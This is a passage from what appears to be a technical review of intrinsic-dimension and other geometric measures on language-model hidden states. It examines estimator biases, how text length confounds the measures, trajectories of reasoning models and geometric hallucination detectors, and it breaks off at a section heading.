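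The problem is a shortage of close neighbours. In d dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2ᵈ times as many points. For d = 20 that is about a million times as many, so Mabrok would have needed almost 2 billion hidden states instead of roughly 1,800. With too few points, even the nearest neighbour is far away compared with the size of the cloud, and the assumption of constant density out to the second neighbour fails. Under ideal conditions, TwoNN and MLE both converge on the true dimension as the sample grows, as Mabrok points out, but this is little help with 1,800 points. Using both estimators doesn't help much either, because they make the same assumptions and err in the same direction.

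Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tried to remove the bias by calibration. If μ is the ratio of the two nearest distances, TwoNN's assumptions imply that d · ln μ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Taking another logarithm gives

average of −ln(ln μ) = ln d + 0.577.

In small samples the average rises more slowly than ln d. Ong and colleagues therefore generated Gaussian clouds of known dimension with the same number of points as the data, fitted a line to the results, and used the line to convert averages into dimensions. Based on their fitted lines, the uncalibrated formula would return about 15 for a 20-dimensional cloud with 100 points and about 17 with 1,000.

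With 2,500 points, the calibrated estimator recovered the dimensions of 10- to 40-dimensional spheres, while TwoNN, GRIDE and MLE gave underestimates that worsened as the dimension rose. But on a standard set of 24 shapes with the same number of points, its average error was 10%, compared with 11% for TwoNN and GRIDE. The calibration also depends on the range of dimensions used to fit the line. Ong and colleagues used 1 to 20 for the standard shapes and 10 to 40 for most of their real data, so a user needs a rough idea of the dimension in advance.

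Estimators that work differently can have the same weakness. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that the WODCap estimator underestimates dimensions above 10 even with many samples.

### Overestimates from noise and even spacing

Intrinsic dimension estimates can be too high even when the sample is small. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested TwoNN on noisy spheres of 1 to 8 dimensions before using it on small neural networks. Each sphere had 500 points in a 32-dimensional space, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 in every coordinate. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of roughly 2 to 18, and it returned 18.7 for a one-dimensional circle. Adly drew no conclusions from the networks' intrinsic dimensions.

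The size of the noise explains most of this. On a circle of radius 1, 500 evenly spread points are about 0.013 apart. Noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates moves a point by about 0.28, more than 20 times that distance. The noise, which has 32 dimensions, then almost entirely determines which points are nearest neighbours. Adding more points would increase the error. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) gives the general rule that local estimators can greatly overestimate the dimension when the noise is about as large as the neighbourhoods.

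Ong and colleagues report a similar effect on a six-dimensional sphere with 2,500 points. TwoNN's estimate was 5.85 without noise, 8.58 with noise of a reported standard deviation of 0.01, and 10.23 with 0.1. The 0.01 figure is hard to believe, because neighbours on such a sphere are about 0.34 apart if its radius is 1, so noise that small should barely matter. Ong and colleagues' own estimator uses the same two distances as TwoNN, and its estimate rose only from 6.10 to 6.16. They took the results for other methods from an earlier survey, which may have specified the noise differently. The error clearly grows with noise, but these figures don't show how much noise produces a given error.

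TwoNN can also be wrong on a cloud with no noise. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, which is one-dimensional, and TwoNN's estimate kept growing as they added points. Each point except the two at the ends has its two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so the ratio of the two distances is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The end points have a ratio of about 2. For 200 points, the averaging formula therefore gives about 200 / (2 ln 2), or 144.

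Hidden states aren't spaced this regularly, but the example shows how much TwoNN depends on the points being independent random samples, which the tokens of a single text are not. A prompt-level cloud of 1,024 tokens in 4,096 dimensions also has fewer points than dimensions, and Mordacq and colleagues consider nearest-neighbour estimators unreliable when the two numbers are similar. Their alternative estimator correctly returned 1 for the helix, and it is equivalent to the persistent homology dimension that Pedashenko and colleagues used on texts.

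It is less certain how much noise matters for language models. A model given the same text twice produces the same hidden states apart from rounding, so there is little measurement noise, but small irrelevant variations could have the same effect. *Less is More* (2025) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.01 per coordinate to 60,000 hidden states from a language model, and TwoNN estimates averaged over many small neighbourhoods stayed stable. We would expect this if the noise moved the hidden states much less than the distance to their neighbours, so the test doesn't rule out errors from larger variations.

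### The participation ratio and sample size

Measures based on singular values also have sample-size problems, and the error has a simple formula for one of them, the participation ratio (PR). PR is the soft count of directions used in IsoScore, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ's are the variances along the principal directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that PR comes out too low when there are few samples.

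The error arises because the calculation compares each text with itself. Suppose we have P texts whose centred hidden states all have length 1. Up to a common factor, the sum of the λ's is then P, and the sum of their squares is the sum of the squared inner products over all P² pairs of texts. In P of these pairs, both members are the same text, so the squared inner product is 1. If s is the average squared inner product between different texts, then

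1/PR = 1/P + (1 − 1/P) · s.

With unlimited texts the first term disappears and the true value is 1/s. For a large sample, this means

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/true.

With 100 texts, a true value of 50 is estimated as about 33 and a true value of 500 as about 83, so a tenfold difference shrinks to a factor of about 2.5. Chun and colleagues' formula has another term for recordings that cover only some of the coordinates, such as those from a fraction of the neurons in a brain region. This term isn't needed for a language model, where every coordinate is available.

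The correction leaves out terms in which the same text appears twice by coincidence, including those that enter through the subtracted average. Chun and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using the last token of each sentence. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low, but it still rose towards the middle layers and fell afterwards. The corrected ratio showed finer differences between layers.

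The formula explains why the overall pattern survived. If P is the same in every layer, a higher true value always gives a higher measured one. With samples of different sizes, the order can reverse. A cloud with a true value of 60 measures about 38 with 100 points, while one with a true value of 50 measures about 48 with 1,000 points. In a prompt-level cloud, P is the number of tokens in the text.

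### Same word or different words

Comparing the intrinsic dimension of two clouds with the same number of points can be misleading if one contains more repeated words. Osman and colleagues found a higher intrinsic dimension for nouns than for prepositions, but the order reversed when both groups had the same number of distinct words. The reversal results from how many neighbours the estimator uses and how often each word occurs.

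Take N passages that end in n different words, with m = N/n passages for each word. Assume that passages with the same last word lie closer together than passages with different last words. Each passage then has m − 1 neighbours with the same last word before any others. GRIDE compares the distance to neighbour number k with the distance to neighbour number k/2, which leaves three possibilities:

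| Passages per word | Neighbour k/2 | Neighbour k | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| m > k | Same word | Same word | One word in different contexts |
| k/2 < m ≤ k | Same word | Different word | A mixture |
| m ≤ k/2 | Different word | Different word | Differences between words |

The change begins when m = k. Since m = N/n, this happens at

n = N/k

different words, and the change is complete at twice that number. With N = 10,000 and k = 128, it begins at about 78 words and ends at about 156.

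Osman and colleagues' sample of ordinary text had more than 2,600 nouns, with about 4 passages each on average, so the noun estimate measured differences between nouns. The sample had only about 43 prepositions, with about 230 passages each on average, so the preposition estimate mostly measured how the same preposition varied across contexts. When each group instead had 25 words with 400 passages per word, both estimates measured how single words varied across contexts, and the preposition estimate was higher.

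This leaves open which group would have the higher estimate if both estimates described differences between words. With k = 512, even 43 equally common prepositions would just meet that condition, since 230 is less than 256. Comparing them with 43 equally common nouns at that scale would answer the question.

The formula has no adjustable settings and predicted the results well. Osman and colleagues varied k from 16 to 512 and plotted the estimated dimension against k/m. The curves for all six scales nearly coincided, and the change started at k/m = 1. The change occurred at the predicted point in all eight models, which had between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. Replacing GRIDE with MLE, or nouns with a mix of word types, gave the same result. All the passages came from English Wikipedia.

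The effect of the number of words reverses at the change. When the estimate describes single words in context, it is higher with fewer words. Each word then has more passages, which Osman and colleagues suggest lets the estimator cover more of the word's contexts. The usual small-sample bias could also explain this, because more points per word reduce underestimation. When the estimate describes differences between words, it rises with the number of words and then levels off. At k = 512, at least 99.4% of a passage's neighbours must end in a different word if there are 2,500 nouns, and at least 99.8% if there are 5,000. The curves for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns were almost identical.

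The assumption that passages cluster by last word holds less well near the output. For the most varied samples, the share of neighbours with the same last word fell from almost 1 to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the final layers. A neighbourhood can therefore go from passages that share a last word to passages with many different ones, even though the texts stay the same. This could explain the second peak that Cheng and colleagues found near the output.

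Ordinary text contains words on both sides of the change. In a sample of 10,000 last tokens, a very common word such as "the" can occur hundreds of times while most words occur only once or twice, so the estimate averages over both kinds of neighbourhood. The mix of words in a sample is the same in every layer, so it can't by itself produce the mid-layer peak. But it can make estimates differ between two collections of text that repeat their last words to different degrees. Estimates from the tokens of a single prompt can differ between prompts for the same reason, which may contribute to the correlation between dimension and variety of vocabulary. Repetition matters less for last-token clouds of prompts to chat models, because those prompts usually end in the same marker and the estimate then always compares one token in different contexts.

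## How far text length explains the measurements

In a prompt-level cloud, each token adds one point, so longer texts give larger samples, and several measures change with sample size regardless of the text's content. Length also differs between the groups that researchers most want to compare, since some models write longer texts than others and harder problems lead to longer solutions. A measure that mostly tracks length can therefore appear to track a text's author or a problem's difficulty.

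### How length enters the formulas

Just as the effective rank of a text of n tokens can't exceed n, its matrix entropy can't exceed ln n.

The Schatten norm depends even more directly on text length. It combines the singular values into one number, (σ₁ᵖ + σ₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p), where the researcher chooses p. With p = 2, its square is the sum of the hidden states' squared magnitudes. If every hidden state has magnitude 10, this norm is 10√n for a text of n tokens, whichever way they point.

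Directness, a measure of trajectories, is the distance from the first hidden state to the last, divided by the length of the path between them. A straight path has a directness of 1. Suppose a path takes n steps of length s in random directions, so that its total length is ns. The squared distance from start to finish is the sum of the squared steps, ns², plus products of different steps, which average out to zero. The distance is then about s√n, and the directness is about

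s√n / (ns) = 1/√n.

The table compares a short text with a long one, assuming hidden states with 4,096 coordinates. The differences come from length alone.

| Measure | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible matrix entropy | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Schatten norm (p = 2) if every hidden state has length 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Resultant length of unrelated directions | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Directness of a random walk | 0.1 | 0.01 |

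(The highest possible entropy stops growing at 4,096 tokens, when there are no more directions to fill.)

A random walk tends to move farther from its start as it gets longer, but hidden states may stay within one region. In the extreme case, each hidden state is an independent draw from the same distribution. With thousands of dimensions, all pairs of states are then about the same distance apart, so the first and last states are about one step apart and directness is about 1/n. A length correction designed for a random walk would be wrong for such a trajectory.

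Length can matter even when each text is only one point in a dataset-level cloud. In the early layers of all three models that Domenichelli and colleagues studied, token count was the best predictor of the intrinsic dimension around a text, and longer excerpts had a higher dimension. Their 46 text features together explained about a quarter of the variation in these layers, but only 7 to 10% after the researchers shuffled the token counts among the texts. Every estimate used 1,000 neighbours, so differences in sample size can't explain the effect of length. Dimension may rise with length because the last token of a longer excerpt can take in information from more earlier tokens. By the middle layers, token count was no longer among the five best predictors in any of the models.

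Short texts also give noisier estimates. Pedashenko and colleagues found that persistent homology dimension varied widely among short texts and stabilized only at about 150 tokens, so they excluded shorter texts. Subtracting the average effect of length doesn't remove this noise.

### Eight measures on texts by eight models

Yusupov and colleagues had eight models rewrite film reviews, simplify scientific abstracts and write new abstracts from titles alone. They then ran the texts through six reading models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, and calculated eight geometric measures. The original abstracts averaged 135 words, while those written from titles averaged between 159 and 279 words, depending on which model wrote them. This made the effects of authorship and length hard to separate.

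On the abstracts written from titles, the Schatten norm and MOM, an intrinsic dimension estimator based on the method of moments, each had a rank correlation above 0.7 with length. The researchers arranged the values in a table with one row per source abstract and one column per author model, then split the total variation into differences between author models, differences between source abstracts and a remainder. They did this both before and after subtracting the values that a straight-line fit predicted from length.

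Author models accounted for 18% of the variation in effective rank before length control and 16% after it. For maximum explainable variance, the share of squared length along the largest direction, the figure was 8% both times. The Schatten norm and the intrinsic dimension estimators MOM and MADA lost most of their ability to separate the author models. The result for effective rank changed little even though effective rank can't exceed the number of tokens. That limit matters little for texts whose effective rank is far below it, and the average lengths differed by less than a factor of two.

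A line fitted to all the author models together can remove more than the effect of length. If one model writes long texts and also has an unusual style, the slope includes part of the effect of style. Estimating the slope separately for each model would avoid this.

Averaging over layers probably made the problem worse. The Schatten norm is largest in the last layers, where it grows with text length, so these layers dominate its average. The intrinsic dimension estimators separated the authors best in the middle layers. Yusupov and colleagues suggest measuring only a band of middle layers but haven't tested this.

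### What is left after length control

On human-written text, the choice of reading model accounted for most of the variation in the measurements even after controlling for text length, which changed the model's share by at most three percentage points. Different reading models could still rank texts in the same order, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers give different readings but agree on which day was warmest.

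The reading models agreed only moderately on how to rank the author models. On the abstracts written from titles, Yusupov and colleagues compared the rankings from each of three larger reading models with those from the others. The average rank correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 for MOM, from 0.42 to 0.49 for CorrInt (an estimator that counts how many pairs of points lie within a given distance), and from 0.20 to 0.30 for the Schatten norm. Some of the agreement on MOM may come from length, because all the reading models processed the same texts.

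MOM and CorrInt were the two estimators that still tracked word variety after length was controlled for, which fits the finding that repeated words change which points are neighbours. However, the measure of word variety, the number of different words divided by the square root of the total number of words, itself depends on length. A text with 70 different words out of 100 scores 7, while one with 200 out of 400 scores 10, even though the longer text repeats words more often.

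This dependence can create a correlation between two otherwise unrelated measures. On the original abstracts, the Schatten norm had a correlation of 0.65 with word variety, but after controlling for length, its correlations with all the text statistics were at most 0.23. Length can also hide a relationship. On the abstracts written from titles, the reported correlation between CorrInt and word variety rose from 0.34 to about 0.54 after controlling for length.

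Adding geometry to text statistics made it easier to identify which model had written a text, by nine percentage points on abstracts written from titles and seven on simplified abstracts. The Schatten norm gave the largest improvement of any single measure, 5.2 percentage points on the abstracts written from titles, even though it mostly reflects length and the text statistics already included a word count. It may have helped because it depends on the number of tokens, and texts with many rare words have more tokens per word. Adding a token count to the text statistics would show how much of the improvement comes from geometry.

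The same problem affects a test of distinguishing human-written from AI-written text. Yusupov and colleagues scored classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a classifier finds every target text without a false alarm. Geometry alone scored 0.95 with Qwen2.5-7B as the reading model, compared with 0.89 for text statistics alone. But geometry scored between 0.68 and 0.81 with four of the six reading models, and it did worse with Llama 3.1 8B than with a Qwen model that has half a billion parameters. The text statistics listed for this test don't include word count, so geometry may have had an advantage because it reflects length.

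They also tested whether geometry can detect damage from quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. CorrInt fell clearly on texts written by Mistral 7B with 2-bit weights, but it didn't clearly separate a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B from the full-precision one. They conclude that geometry detects only severe damage. The positive result comes from a single 2-bit model. Strong compression can also make a model's texts shorter, longer or more repetitive, so simple counts of length and repetition might have detected the damage just as well.

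### Harder problems and longer trajectories

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and it gets longer on harder problems. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) asked whether the trajectory of hidden states also changes with difficulty. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained models from the same families, such as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 1,500 problems were split equally among competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once).

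To put the problems on one scale of difficulty within each subject, they used the success rates of 32 models and the formula

P(model j solves problem i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − bᵢ)),

where θ is the model's ability and b the problem's difficulty. They recorded hidden states at every tenth token of the working, in five layers, and calculated the directness of each trajectory.

Without length control, harder problems had less direct trajectories. The median rank correlation for the reasoning models on programming problems was −0.73. Longer paths are less direct anyway, so for each model and layer the researchers fitted

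D = β₀ + β₁ ln N + ε,

where D is the average directness on a problem and N the average number of tokens in the working. They then correlated the remainder, ε, with difficulty. Suppose the line predicts a directness of 0.030 for 2,000 tokens and 0.010 for 10,000. An easy problem with 2,000 tokens and a directness of 0.028 has a remainder of −0.002, and a hard one with 10,000 tokens and a directness of 0.013 has a remainder of +0.003. The hard problem's path is less direct than the easy one's, but more direct than expected for its length.

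This reversed the result for reasoning models in all three subjects. The table shows the median correlations between difficulty and directness after length control.

| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The two groups of models differ clearly only on programming problems, so the claim that reasoning models "move differently" depends mainly on those problems. The effect was also much weaker when the models failed. On programming problems, the reasoning models' median was +0.40 for correct attempts and +0.10 for incorrect ones.

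The definition of the working may explain part of the gap in programming. For ordinary models, the researchers counted only the text before the first block of code, which leaves out most of the solution. The working typically ended 38% of the way through the output in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compared with 97% in the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The gap was small in the other two subjects, where ordinary models usually work in plain text until they state the answer. Gjølbye and colleagues found that the gap in programming persisted when they used other boundaries, although the correlations for ordinary models changed by up to 0.22.

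Length also explained most of the apparent link between difficulty and dimension. On programming problems, the correlation between difficulty and the TwoNN estimate for reasoning models went from −0.41 to +0.03 after controlling for length. The correlation between difficulty and the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance fell from +0.65 to +0.18.

It isn't clear what the remaining link with directness reflects. In the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it coincided with more frequent changes of strategy and expressions of doubt in the text. The correlation stayed at 0.48 after the researchers removed the directions from which a linear probe could read a problem's difficulty. But these were only three of 3,584 dimensions, and removing them would hardly change any distances, so the test had little chance of finding an effect.

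### The result depends on the correction

Gjølbye and colleagues tried three other ways of controlling for length. The first fits directness as a linear function of 1/√N, the form expected for a random walk. The second fits a line to the logarithms of directness and length, which suits any power of N, including the 1/N of independent draws. The third needs no formula because it compares problems only within groups of similar length.

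The table shows how well each alternative agreed with the ln N correction on which models had the strongest link to difficulty. It also includes curvature variability, which measures how unevenly the path bends.

| Alternative correction | Agreement for directness | Agreement for curvature variability |
|---|---|---|
| Line in 1/√N | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Line in the logarithms of both | −0.003 | 0.95 |
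| Groups of similar length | −0.62 | 0.50 |

The researchers prefer the ln N correction partly because its results agree with those of the 1/√N correction. But if directness falls like 1/N, both corrections leave a U-shaped remainder, with the shortest and longest trajectories above the fitted line. The researchers checked that the remainder had little rank correlation with length, but that can also be true of a U-shaped remainder.

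They also report that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming remains under all four corrections. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement of −0.62 between corrections, if that figure covers the 11 models on those problems. If two corrections both ranked all six reasoning models above all five ordinary ones, their rank correlation would be at least 0.5.

Curvature variability gives more consistent results, perhaps because the correction doesn't fully remove the effect of length. It still correlated moderately with length after the correction. For reasoning models on programming problems, its median correlation with difficulty was about −0.5 with the ln N correction but only −0.02 within groups of similar length.

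The raw correlation of −0.73 is clearly misleading, but the corrected +0.41 is not well established. Measuring only the first thousand tokens of every attempt would avoid having to choose a correction formula. This might still detect the effect, because the corrected correlation on programming problems was already present in the first 10% of the working and hardly changed after that.

### A reasoning score that may reward long answers

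Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, propose a "reasoning health" score that needs no correct answers. They tested it on models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families and report rank correlations above 0.9 with scores on reasoning benchmarks. The score is

H = ln(D_vocabulary) · V / e^(0.1 · D_trajectory),

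where the two D's are the intrinsic dimensions of the model's token lookup table and of its trajectories. V is the "information volume" of a trajectory with T tokens and d coordinates. In terms of the singular values s of the centred trajectory,

V = ½ Σ ln(1 + d·sᵢ²/T).

A centred trajectory has at most T − 1 nonzero singular values, so longer answers can add more terms to the sum. Suppose there are 4,096 coordinates and every nonzero squared singular value is also 4,096. V is then about 600 with 100 such values and about 4,900 with 1,000. V would increase less for real trajectories, which are less evenly spread. V also grows with d, so wider models tend to score higher.

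The models could write up to 15,000 tokens per question. If the better ones wrote longer answers, length could explain much of the correlation with benchmark scores. Ma and colleagues recomputed their measures on shortened trajectories, but they don't report how well the score predicts benchmark results at equal length. They state that none of their controls, including the shortened trajectories, reproduced the stable, low-dimensional pattern. Read literally, that would mean length does matter. Another control shuffled the hidden states within each trajectory, which can't change intrinsic dimension or V because neither depends on order. The controls therefore don't rule out length as an explanation.

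### Whether length control removes real signal

If difficulty makes a solution longer and also changes its path, a correction for length may remove some of the change in the path as well. A simple model shows how much. Let L be length and B difficulty, both scaled to a variance of 1, with a correlation of r. Suppose directness is

D = aL + cB + noise.

A line fitted to length alone has the slope a + cr, because length partly stands in for difficulty. Subtracting that line leaves c(B − rL) plus noise, and the covariance of this remainder with difficulty is

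c(1 − r²).

With r = 0.8, only 36% of the direct effect c remains. If the relationships are linear, the correction weakens the effect but can't change its sign. So overcorrection can't explain why the correlation turned positive in the experiments on reasoning models, though a badly fitting curve might.

Correcting for length also removes any effect that works through length. This suits a researcher who wants to know whether equally long trajectories differ in shape. Someone who only wants to predict difficulty has no reason to discard length, but can get it by counting tokens, without measuring hidden states.

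Models represent text length internally, so length isn't just a nuisance added by the measurement. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict the length of an answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. On the Countdown task, where the prompt determines the answer's length, the probe for a Llama model was off by about 5 tokens on average, compared with 150 for always guessing the median. On ordinary-language tasks, the probes' errors were 57 to 88% as large as those from guessing the median. Removing everything related to length can therefore remove information that the model encodes about its own answer.

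*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) controls for length in the hidden states themselves. Its probe separates plausible descriptions of research methods from specious ones, which were systematically shorter. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.81 within subject areas. The researchers used linear regression to find the direction in the hidden states that best predicted length, then removed it. The probe's AUROC across subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79. This drop of 0.13 could overstate the probe's reliance on length, because the removed direction may also have carried information about plausibility, or understate it, because any nonlinear trace of length would remain.

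The available methods make different errors:

| Method | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cut texts to the same number of tokens | Every cloud has the same number of points | Loses the ends of long texts and excludes short ones |
| Write test texts of equal length | Keeps whole texts | Works only for specially written examples |
| Compare within groups of similar length | Needs no formula | Leaves few texts per group, and some difference in length |
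| Subtract a fitted line or curve | Uses all the texts | A poor fit leaves length in, and a good one may remove real differences |
| Remove a length direction from the hidden states | Works before any measure is computed | Removes only linear information, and whatever else shares the direction |

The Schatten norm with p = 2 grows like √n, where n is the number of tokens, so how well a straight line approximates it depends on the range of lengths. Between 100 and 300 tokens, a line through the two endpoints is about 3% too low at 200 tokens, which is accurate enough for abstracts. Between 100 and 10,000 tokens, such a line is 36% too low at 2,500 tokens, so it would fail for reasoning traces.

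Using texts of equal length avoids this problem where feasible. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) examined how hidden states move as a sentence's meaning becomes more refined, using sentences of about 10 to 13 tokens. The average length grew by at most 0.8 tokens from the first version to the last. The control sentences grew by about as much, so the increase largely cancels out when the two sets are compared.

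## Whether geometry separates true answers from false ones

A language model can write a false answer as fluently as a true one. Checking every answer against documents is slow, and so is asking the same question many times to see whether the answers agree. The hidden states are available after a single pass through the model. If the hidden states for false answers had a recognizable shape, a detector could use it to flag errors without access to the correct answers.

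### Two early proposals

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proposed that false answers have a higher intrinsic dimension than true ones. They reasoned that a true answer resembles human writing, while a false one follows the model's own distribution. A human question followed by a false answer would then mix two distributions, which should take more dimensions to describe.

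They used dataset-level clouds of 2,000 answers and estimated a separate dimension around every point. If r(j) is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour and T is the number of neighbours, the basic estimate is

dimension = 1 / (average of ln(r(T)/r(j)) for j = 1, …, T − 1).

With T = 500 and a correction for uneven density, the average AUROC over four sets of questions was 0.746 for Llama 2 7B and 0.764 for Llama 2 13B. The best competing method, semantic entropy, scored 0.694 and 0.736. It samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Yin and colleagues chose the layer without using any labels, which makes their comparison fairer than many later ones. But their lead mostly disappeared when the prompt included five worked examples. On HotpotQA, a set of trivia-like questions, the scores were then 0.729 against 0.728 for the smaller model and 0.769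 against 0.781 for the larger one.

Detection improved as T grew and was best when T was close to the size of the whole dataset, where the estimate is hardly local. An answer that lies far from all the others is about equally far from each of them, so its log ratios are close to 0 and its estimated dimension is high. The detector may therefore mostly pick out unusual answers. The dimension also tended to rise during instruction tuning while accuracy improved, so a low dimension does not indicate a more truthful model.

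Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues took a different approach in *LLM-Check* (2024). Their hidden score uses the prompt-level cloud of the question and answer together. For m tokens whose hidden states form the rows of a matrix H with singular values σᵢ,

hidden score = (1/m) ln det(HHᵀ) = (2/m) Σ ln σᵢ.

The determinant is the squared volume of the box that has the hidden states as its edges. It also equals the product of the squared distances from each hidden state to the space spanned by the earlier ones. The hidden score is the average logarithm of these squared distances, so it is high when each token adds something the earlier tokens lack. Two perpendicular hidden states of length 10 give a score of ½ ln(100 × 100) = 4.6. If the second is only 1 away from the line through the first, the score is ½ ln(100 × 1) = 2.3.

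Sriramanan and colleagues hoped that false statements would spread the hidden states out and raise the score, but the effect was small. On FAVA-Annotation, a collection of passages that people had checked for errors, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.58 in three models, compared with 0.52 to 0.57 for measures based on the models' output probabilities. On passages into which GPT-3 had inserted errors, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.51 with Llama 2, while the best probability measure had 0.77. Their best FAVA-Annotation results, 0.68 to 0.72, came from an attention score that averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself and doesn't use the shape of the hidden states.

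### Planted faults in templated answers

*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tested what these measures respond to by introducing faults one at a time. All the answers were numbers in a fixed template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438". The questions covered multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word occurs in a sequence. Llama 3.1 8B read the finished texts and did not generate any of the errors itself.

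The table gives the AUROC for the most severe version of each fault.

| Fault | Hidden score, multiplication | Hidden score, all subjects | Matrix entropy, multiplication | Matrix entropy, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Hedged with a word such as "probably" | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Answers a different question | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
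| Repeated with changing numbers | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cut off early | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

Only the first row is about truth in the ordinary sense. A hedged answer can still be correct, and so can the part of an answer written before it was cut off.

The hidden score detected wrong numbers well in multiplication, moderately in history (0.69) and barely in counting (0.53). With all subjects together, it was close to guessing. The scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so a threshold that suits multiplication does not work for history.

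Even these figures are optimistic. For each one, Yeats and colleagues chose the highest-scoring of 32 layers after seeing which answers were wrong. For the largest errors, the hidden score's best layer was 30 in multiplication, 16 in history and 14 in counting. Someone building a detector would have to choose a layer beforehand. Even a useless measure will usually score a little above 0.5 at the best of 32 layers.

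### Length as an explanation for two of the faults

Yeats and colleagues conclude that different measures capture different kinds of fault, with matrix entropy responding to incoherence. For repeated and truncated answers, length is a simpler explanation, since repetition makes a text longer and truncation makes it shorter. This is an inference, because they did not control for length, but it accounts for the direction of all the extreme values in the last two rows.

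An AUROC of 0.00 means that almost every truncated answer had lower entropy than almost every complete one. Because the table shows the best layer, this was true in all 32 layers. Reversing the sign would give a nearly perfect detector of truncation.

Matrix entropy tends to rise with the number of tokens, especially when the first token has a very long hidden state, as it does in most layers of Llama models. Suppose the first token's hidden state has a squared length of 1,000,000, the others each have a squared length of 100, and all are perpendicular to one another. The entropy is about 0.03 with 30 other tokens and about 0.06 with 60. This small difference is enough to rank every longer text above every shorter one if the texts are otherwise nearly the same.

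The hidden score should instead tend to fall as a text gets longer, because it is an average over tokens and later tokens usually have more earlier ones to overlap with. Repeating the whole answer makes the overlap extreme. This fits the 0.00 for repeated answers and the 0.99 for truncated ones. Sriramanan and colleagues divided by m to remove the explicit dependence on length, but this doesn't remove the dependence that comes from overlap.

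The differences between subjects also fit this explanation. Multiplication questions are all about equally long, whereas counting questions contain word sequences that probably vary in length. If so, cutting off the end of an answer should matter less in counting, and the matrix entropy's AUROC for truncated answers was 0.50 in counting, compared with 0.00 in multiplication.

Length doesn't explain all the results in the table. Adding "probably" makes a text longer, which should lower the hidden score, yet the score rose clearly in at least one layer. Comparing answers that repeat with changing numbers to answers that repeat the same correct number equally often would show how much of the incoherence result is due to length.

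The hidden score may have detected answers to a different question only because they lacked a copy of the prompt's words. The template repeats the question inside the answer, so relevant answers contain that copy. Both in multiplication and over all subjects, the score detected irrelevance best in the first layer, where hidden states contain little beyond which words occur.

### Comparing an answer with altered versions of itself

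To remove the differences between subjects, Yeats and colleagues compared each answer with six altered versions of it, made by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5 to the number. If f is the score of the original text, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the six altered scores, the normalized score is

f* = (f − μ)/s.

A correct answer should score lower than its altered neighbours, while a wrong one should not. For the smallest errors across all subjects, comparing each answer with these neighbours raised the AUROC at layer 30 from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and from 0.55 to 0.96 for matrix entropy. The comparison also keeps text length nearly constant, so length is unlikely to explain this result.

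The method needs seven passes through the model instead of one. It also requires finding the exact words that constitute the answer, which Yeats and colleagues suggest giving to another language model, and deciding what counts as a nearby alternative. That decision is easy for a product or a year, but much harder for a medical recommendation or a paragraph of legal advice. In the experiment, the altered answers may often have included the right one, since one of the six alterations corrected any answer that was wrong by 1. But the normalized score also separated larger errors in the late layers, so this can't be the only reason the method worked.

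The test also can't show how the method would do on a model's own mistakes. A model that can multiply 46 by 53 will assign a higher probability to 2438 than to 2439, and the hidden states near the output may reflect only that difference. If the model itself had produced 2439, that number might best fit its own calculation, and the normalized score could then favour the error. The study doesn't compare the probabilities of the seven numbers, which would have been an obvious baseline.

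Some detectors seem to respond to how a benchmark's false answers were produced, which is another reason results with planted errors can be misleading. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) used sentence encoders, separate models that turn a whole text into one vector, to check whether a question's vector was closer to the true answer than to the false one. It was closer for 88 to 97% of answer pairs in HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers on request, but for only 69 to 78% of 212 pairs in which a person had made up the false answer from memory and the two answers were matched in length. The same person made up all 212 false answers, so the drop is only suggestive.

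### Answer length as a baseline

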